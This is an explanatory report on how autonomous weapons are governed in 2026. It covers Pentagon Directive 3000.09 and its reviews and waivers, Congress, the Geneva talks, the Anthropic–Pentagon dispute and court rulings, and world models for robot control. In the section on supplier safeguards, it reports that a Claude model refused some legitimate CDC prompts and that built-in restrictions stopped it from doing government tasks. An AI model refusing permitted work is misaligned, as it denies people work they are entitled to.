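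The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) show how easily a state can leave a commitment of this kind without a formal withdrawal. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the next text, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

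### Testing duties

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to particular officials. It requires developers to test semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone without a radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to break off.

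The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Developers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest level possible. This is reasonable, because minimizing the risk would mean never firing the weapon. But one official might accept one wrong strike in 100, while another might accept only one in 10,000, which takes a hundred times as many trials to demonstrate. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, so a number may exist outside the directive.

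Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Engineers must check that software changes have not weakened its safety features, and officials must watch for changes on the battlefield that require new tests. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data.

These duties can conflict. If an enemy repaints its trucks every ten days and retesting takes three weeks, a unit has to fly with either outdated or untested software. The directive contains no rule for choosing between them, but it encourages automated tests and simulation, which would shorten the delay.

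### Two rounds of approval

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

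The first round covers designs and plans. The officials check that the weapon would let commanders exercise appropriate judgement, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that its developers have a credible test plan. Government lawyers also complete a preliminary review. In the second round, the officials look at the test results, the operators' training and the full legal review. All three officials must approve the weapon.

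A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. If officials approved a drone for attacks on ships, its developers could not retrain it to attack trucks without a new review. The rule is less clear for routine retraining. If developers retrain a model that already targets trucks to recognise striped ones, it has a new algorithm but the same purpose, and officials would have to decide whether the difference is substantial.

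Laboratories can build autonomous prototypes without these reviews. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. But calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from the second review, because putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding.

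### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation, and human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships, such as the Phalanx gun.

The 2023 revision extended this second exemption to "networked defense" of bases, in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense infers that such a weapon could keep firing after it lost contact with a remote supervisor. Continued firing could save a base if an enemy jammed its network before a missile attack, but it could also lead to accidents like Patriot's. The directive does not expressly allow unsupervised firing in this case, but it defines a supervised weapon by its design, which a broken link does not change.

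Another exemption, also new in 2023, covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, as long as the weapons attack only equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". Almost any weapon could threaten a robot dog that carries supplies through enemy territory, so its owners could give it an autonomous cannon and let it fight a nearby tank formation, even though tanks usually have people inside.

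The wording supports Kallenborn's concern. The exemption for bases and crewed ships is limited to intercepting attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. The uncrewed-vehicle exemption still applies only to supervised weapons, so a drone built to find and attack targets while out of radio contact would need the review. A final exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming.

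The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. Neither a waiver nor an exemption removes the separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality.

### What is known of the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that in 2023, however, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. That August, a senior official said that the department had started the review process under the new version, but that the details were classified. The department may therefore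 have approved or rejected weapons, or waived reviews, without announcing it.

Breaking Defense suggests two explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the ability to kill, or the Pentagon had granted waivers to any that did. A third possibility is that developers kept an operator in the decision to avoid the review.

Suppose a programme manager can either include an autonomous mode and wait nine months for approval, or have an operator choose each target and skip the review. If the radio link works on 95 per cent of flights, few attacks would fail because the operator lost contact, so the manager will probably choose the operator. The review requirement has then changed the design even though no review took place. If jamming cuts the link on half of all flights, the autonomous mode may be worth the wait. A count of zero reviews could therefore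 mean that the rule had no effect or that it affected many designs.

Confusion about the rules may also have discouraged developers, since anyone who wrongly thought the directive banned autonomous weapons would have had no reason to propose one. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS argued that the Pentagon's research organisations needed a clearer understanding of what the directive did and did not say. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that the old version had not made clear whom to approach or how to begin.

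The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise developers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". A clearer process can therefore increase the number of autonomous weapons, even if each one gets a more careful review.

### The 2026 rewrite

Pentagon rules already required the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Trump signed the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews to keep up with AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The rules could now change every year while a weapon is being developed.

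Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) noted that the memorandum aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether the Pentagon had sufficiently analysed the risks of changing the rules so quickly. He warned of friendly fire and of harm to civilians in countries that host US forces.

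His most original argument was that an accident might lead an ally to withdraw the bases or overflight permission that the United States relies on. That would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. The letter includes no example of such a plot, but enemies already use decoys to waste each other's ammunition, so it isn't far-fetched. Even a commander who cares only about military power therefore has a reason to test weapons properly.

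Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this threat and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. But the revision he objected to did not yet exist. A short deadline makes careless drafting more likely, though a new version could also close gaps, such as the uncertain status of software that assigns targets to drones.

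The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued a new directive, so it is unknown whether the testing duties, reviews or exemptions have changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released. Since the law requires notice of any change within 30 days, some members of Congress may know before the public does.

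### What Congress has done

Congress has mainly used statutes to get information. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive and report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing each waiver, giving the reason, describing the weapon and estimating how long the waiver will last.

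This law also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not avoid it by replacing Directive 3000.09 with a new directive. But Congress might not hear of a waiver until a month after the weapon went into action, and the secretary can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

The waiver notice also depends on what the directive requires, because the Pentagon needs a waiver only for a weapon that would otherwise need the senior review. If a new directive exempted every drone that attacks vehicles, the Pentagon could field them all and have no waivers to report. Congress would have to rely on the notice of the change and the annual report.

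The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the existing review a statutory requirement and also set requirements for the weapons themselves. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected their targets. The bill draws heavily on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. His aim was to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

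Read strictly, the supervision rule would be tougher than the directive, which allows unsupervised weapons once senior officials approve them. Under a looser reading, a drone with a radio might count as a system that "allows for" supervision, even when the radio does not work. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee did not intend a general ban. The bill's only categorical prohibition is on using them in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

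The bill would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of its more useful provisions, since the Army had reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991 and did not act on them. The database would not help with drones that hit the wrong target while out of contact, unless someone investigated the strikes afterwards.

The bill gives much of the work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Suppose the cut reduced the number of weapons the office can evaluate each year from 30 to ten, while 20 arrived. If the law prohibits fielding a weapon without an evaluation, the backlog would grow by ten weapons a year. Otherwise, those ten would enter service unevaluated.

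The House committee's version would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues in its own update, but it is less specific and defers more to the department. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, and both chambers would have to agree on one text.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules were under revision, the Pentagon reorganised to obtain more drones faster. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management*. On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

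*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planned headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons.

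Creating a new unified combatant command requires a statute. But according to the memo of 30 November, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers without new legislation. The need for a statute may therefore affect the command's formal status more than its work. Congress may also not oppose the command, since the Senate committee's bill would create one for robotics and autonomous systems.

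The directive would apply to the new command too. It requires combatant commanders to get approval before modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption. This matters because a software update could let a drone strike without waiting for an operator. Still, a four-star officer under orders to field drones quickly would be a powerful advocate for approvals and waivers.

### The Geneva talks

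Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

States came to the November 2026 review conference in Geneva with some common ground. Their expert group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint reported that the group's draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines the judgement that the United States prefers with the control that campaigners want, and "context appropriate" leaves each state plenty of room to interpret both.

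States disagreed mainly over whether new rules should be legally binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They argued that the existing law of war was not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Reuters also named Israel among the opponents.

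The size of the majority for a legally binding instrument depends on whether states that are only open to negotiating one count as supporters, since they may still reject the result. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 supporters, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The expert group received a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding until the draft is complete.

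The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is stronger than the previous one because it requires the group to write an instrument by a deadline. The previous review conferencePreviously told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. But the hardest disagreement remains, and the states that blocked binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

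Even if the parties adopted a protocol at the end of 2028, it could hardly apply before the second half of 2029, because under the convention a protocol comes into force six months after 20 states accept it. It would bind only the states that accept it, so it would not apply to the United States or Russia without their consent.

Some observers told Reuters that states should be prepared to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could stop them. Supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty did this, and neither the United States nor Russia joined. Such a treaty might still pressure countries that do not join and discourage companies in member states from supplying parts, but it would not legally bind some of the countries most likely to deploy the weapons.

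The landmine treaty also shows how a ban can fail when its members want the weapon again. Several European states accepted the ban while they saw little need for mines, but have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if its members joined before the weapons were much use to them.

### Effects on deployment

There is no publicly known case in which a declared principle, the senior review or the Geneva talks stopped a country from deploying an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon is secretive about its reviews, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

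Better evidence that policy has an effect comes from weapons that can do more than their users allow. Just Security writes that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous, and it has found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon. But its main example is Anduril's Altius, which may be limited by distrust of the software rather than by policy. Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could be a clearer test if the craft work well enough for someone to request approval to field them.

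Supporters of the directive can point to its effects on design and training. Engineers must build interfaces that operators understand, and they must limit where and for how long a weapon can attack. Commanders must train people on the weapon's weaknesses as well as its controls. Several of these duties address faults that contributed to the Patriot accidents, and they apply even to weapons that don't go through the senior review. A developer who expects three officials to ask about risks to civilians also has a reason to consider those risks early, when changes are cheap.

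Critics reply that none of this prevents the Pentagon from building what it wants. Horowitz himself said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that it is "not a policy of self-restraint". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. The Pentagon both builds the weapons and grants the waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

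The critics are right that the directive does not stop the Pentagon from having such weapons, but it was never meant to. Its supporters' case depends on whether officials send back unsafe weapons, and there is no public record of a single refusal. The Pentagon could publish yearly counts of reviews, refusals, redesigns and waivers without naming any weapon. If the reviews had led to many redesigns, those figures would be the strongest evidence in the directive's favour.

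## Limits set by AI and robotics companies

A company can also restrict military autonomy by refusing to supply it. The Pentagon relies on private developers for its most capable AI models, and several of these developers have at some point ruled out work on weapons. A refusal could stop a weapon that government rules allow if the military cannot get an adequate substitute elsewhere.

### What a supplier can enforce

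A supplier can refuse to sell, or sell under a contract that forbids certain uses. It can publish a usage policy, which lists the uses that customers agree to avoid. It can also build safeguards into the product, for example by training a model to refuse some requests.

AI suppliers often cannot see how customers use their models on classified networks. The most detailed public account comes from a lawsuit by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and made a version called Claude Gov for national security users. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or access, change or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring software cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore "a purely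 contractual limit". Anthropic would have to learn of any violation from a contractor or a journalist before it could complain.

A model trained to refuse a request will still refuse it on a network its developer cannot access. But the model has to recognise the forbidden use. A request to rank ten vehicles by how dangerous they are could come from an instructor, an analyst or a program that will strike whichever vehicle is ranked first. Training can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

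OpenAI chose to keep running the system itself. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with classifiers that OpenAI can update to check that nobody crosses its red lines. The company does not put its models on edge devices, which would include a drone's onboard computer, so the models can't run on a drone that has to work without a radio link. This restriction alone would not stop a model in a data centre from assigning targets to connected drones, so OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers to detect that.

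| Restraint | What the supplier can do once the system runs on a classified network |
|---|---|
| Refusal to sell | Withhold its own model, but not a competitor's |
| Contract term or usage policy | Complain, sue or end the contract, if it learns of a breach |
| Training | Rely on the model to refuse, and change its behaviour only by supplying a new version |
| Cloud service with classifiers | Detect or block some uses, as long as the customer lets it run the service |

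### Pledges and reversals

Google made the best-known corporate promise to limit military AI. In 2017, the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. After thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity and training.

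In February 2025, Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should support national security. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and Google did not need anyone's permission to drop it. The pledge changed what Google built, but Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

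Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted the ban on military and warfare uses but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. Shooting down a drone is a use of a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the remaining rule evidently left room for interpretation.

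In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including China's Unitree, pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They also said that they would review customers' plans for the robots "when possible", and that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

It is hard to tell whether companies have kept the pledge, because a customer can attach a rifle to a robot after delivery. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed an exercise with Cambodia that included a gun mounted on a robot dog closely resembling a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military, but an army can buy a commercial robot through a reseller, so the company could have kept its promise even if the robot was one of its own. Armies can also buy from companies that never signed,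 such as Ghost Robotics, a US competitor of Boston Dynamics that had already displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle in 2021.

### The "any lawful use" policy

The Pentagon no longer wants suppliers to limit how it uses their AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this clause cannot forbid a lawful use that it considers dangerous or wrong. The Pentagon must still obey the law and its own directive on autonomous weapons, but neither bans these weapons.

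The Pentagon and Anthropic argued for months over Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic, which already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, agreed to remove most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

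On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

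Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the Pentagon then gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

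The two sides were still negotiating. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified the designation two days earlier, wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic's refusal rested on

Anthropic's two restrictions have different justifications. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argues that where such surveillance is legal, it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. More accurate surveillance software would not remove that objection and might strengthen it.

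He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them, but did not argue that a machine should never decide to kill. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable. He added that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today".

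Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons would therefore lapse if models became reliable enough and someone built the guardrails. Better models alone would not provide those guardrails, since oversight also depends on commanders and procedures. Amodei did not set an acceptable error rate or say who would judge whether either condition had been met, so in practice Anthropic would decide. Anthropic also said in court that giving up its restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", but that statement covers both restrictions, so it is weak evidence of a separate moral objection to autonomous weapons.

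The weapons restriction also probably did not constrain the Pentagon in early 2026. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If both were right, removing the restriction would not have changed what the Pentagon was about to field.

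However, they may have meant different things. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely", which seems to exclude weapons that a person supervises and can stop. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", could be broader. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the whole dispute might depend on such definitions.

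### The case for each side

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights, rather than company executives, who answer to neither voters nor military commanders. Parnell called "all lawful purposes" a simple, common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

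An unclear restriction makes this risk worse. Suppose a base uses Claude to help coordinate guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. This is lawful, but officers might not know whether it counted as lethal autonomous warfare, and they could not settle the question during an attack. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but a policy that requires phone calls for exceptions is poorly suited to missile defence.

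The Pentagon also pointed to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's part in the operation, and Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

Anthropic replied that it knew its models' failures better than a customer could and was not trying to run military operations. It said that it had stated its restrictions openly in a contract and could not disable a deployed model. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and argued that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy something else without labelling the company a threat to national security.

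This is a strong reply to the designation but a weaker one to the worry behind it. The Pentagon can test each new version of Claude before approving it, but tests are poor at finding rare refusals, as they are with other rare faults. The same uncertainty supports Anthropic's position on weapons, because a model that is too unpredictable to trust with a supporting task cannot be trusted to choose whom to kill.

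### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to bring two cases because each designation rested on its own statute. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this description. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's conduct in the press. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

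On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law on government technology purchases, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

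Anthropic argued before the D.C. Circuit that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

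Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as a defence against deceptive, deliberately subversive acts, not against a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees and warns that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable. On the majority's reading, almost any software restriction that a supplier can enforce and the Pentagon finds unreasonable might qualify as a risk.

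The two rulings are compatible on the law, because only one of the statutes requires an adversary. They conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism, while the appeals court found that it was responding to the refusal of an essential contract term.

The appeals court's explanation accounts for the loss of the contract, but Lin's better fits the severity of the punishment. The timing fits both, since Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Hegseth had required the clause in all AI contracts since January, which suggests that the Pentagon would have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had stayed silent. But that requirement does not explain why the Pentagon also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly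 hostile manner through the press". The government also told the California court that it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

The September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

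### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It described three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and told the government it should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

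The contract is weaker than the red lines. As the blogger drew337494 points out in *Perfectly Transparent*, it allows "all lawful purposes" and says that the Pentagon will not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". US policy does not require human control of each strike, so the clause seems to forbid only what another rule already forbids. On its own, it would not stop an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had approved.

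OpenAI believes its contract preserves today's rules even if the government later relaxes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this is probably wrong, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. If they are right, a new directive could remove the contract's restriction without an amendment.

OpenAI's prohibitions are narrower than Anthropic's were, but OpenAI has a stronger means of enforcing them because it runs the service and can look for violations. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its prohibitions. OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for the technical safeguards but much less so for the legal ones. The best protection would combine Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's access. The Pentagon might well resist,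 because such access also lets a supplier interfere.

The Pentagon had other options. In January, before the break, it was planning to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Hegseth's order would require any new contract for Grok to allow any lawful use.

### Substitution and leverage

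One company's refusal has less effect if a competitor is willing, because the military needs only one supplier to agree. If each of five capable suppliers had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

A supplier with a much better product has more leverage. Let *V*₁ be the value of the best model to the military, *V*₂ the value of the next best, *s* the cost of switching and *r* the cost of living with the best supplier's restriction. Comparing only these costs, the military should accept the restriction if

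*r* ≤ *V*₁ − *V*₂ + *s*.

Suppose the best model is worth 100 to the military, the next best is worth 85, and switching costs 5. The military should then tolerate a restriction that lowers the best model's value by up to 20. If the competitor's model improves to 97, that maximum falls to 8. Meanwhile, as models get better at controlling weapons, a ban on that use deprives the military of more value. Progress can therefore reduce a supplier's leverage in both ways, unless the supplier stays well ahead of its competitors.

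By this formula, the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms, because both sides suggested that the restrictions had little effect on its operations at the time. The Pentagon may have been thinking about future uses, or worried that a concession to Anthropic would encourage every other supplier to ask for one. It may also have cared about who sets such restrictions, which the formula leaves out.

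There is some evidence that a company is protected when its product is hard to replace. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes sense only if he thought replacing it would be difficult. The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it in April. The models' capabilities helped maintain the relationship, but the Pentagon did not accept the two restrictions in return, so Anthropic did not gain control over how the military used its product.

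The military can also make refusal more expensive. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million by refusing. It told the court that the designation and the wider ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The September ruling means other suppliers have to consider the risk of a similar penalty. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

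Employees push for limits on military work. Their protests helped end Google's work on Project Maven, and in 2026 staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. A company that depends on a few researchers may fear losing them more than losing a contract.

Most of today's autonomous functions would be unaffected even if every maker of large language models refused military work. The small neural networks on Ukraine's drones, for example, often come from companies that make only weapons. A refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI matters more for software that plans missions, combines intelligence and assigns targets, because general-purpose models are more useful there and fewer suppliers can match them.

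## World models and general-purpose robot control

Large language models can control robots as well as plan missions and merge intelligence. By November 2026, they held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Most software on today's attack drones does one job, such as tracking a truck, whereas a robot clearing a table must handle many kinds of objects and account for how each will move when touched.

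Researchers are trying two main ways to give machines this ability. World models predict what an action will do, and vision-language-action models turn a camera image and an instruction directly into a movement.

### Predicting the next state

A world model estimates

*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

the probability of each possible next state *s*′, given the current state *s* and an action *a*. For a robot arm at a table, the state might be the positions of the arm and a mug, and the action might be a push. The model gives probabilities because the robot rarely knows everything that matters. The same push might move the mug 5 cm on a dry table and 8 cm on a wet one.

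Engineers have long written models like this by hand, using the laws of motion. That works well for a rolling cart but is much harder for a damp towel on a chair, so researchers train neural networks on recordings instead. Each moment in a recording supplies a state, an action and the next state, and training adjusts the network to give that next state a higher probability. Nobody has to label the recordings, because the next frame serves as the correct answer.

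To predict further ahead, the software feeds the predicted state back into the model along with the next action. Errors can grow quickly this way. If each step multiplies the error by 1.1, an error of 1 mm becomes about 17 mm after 30 steps.

### Planning with predictions

A robot can use a world model to compare plans before it moves. Suppose an arm has to push a mug to a mark near the edge of a table. The software generates several sequences of pushes, and the world model predicts how each one ends. The software then scores the results, for example with

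score = −(distance from the mark in cm + *c* × chance that the mug falls),

where *c* is the cost that the designers assign to a broken mug.

| Plan | Distance from the mark | Chance of a fall | Score if *c* = 100 | Score if *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard push | 2 cm | 10% | −12 | −3 |
| One gentle push | 12 cm | 1% | −13 | −12.1 |
| Two gentle pushes | 4 cm | 2% | −6 | −4.2 |

If *c* is 100, two gentle pushes score best. The robot makes only the first push and then takes a new image of the table. If the mug slid further than predicted, the software plans again from the mug's real position and may choose a shorter second push. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Each new image replaces a prediction, so errors have less time to grow.

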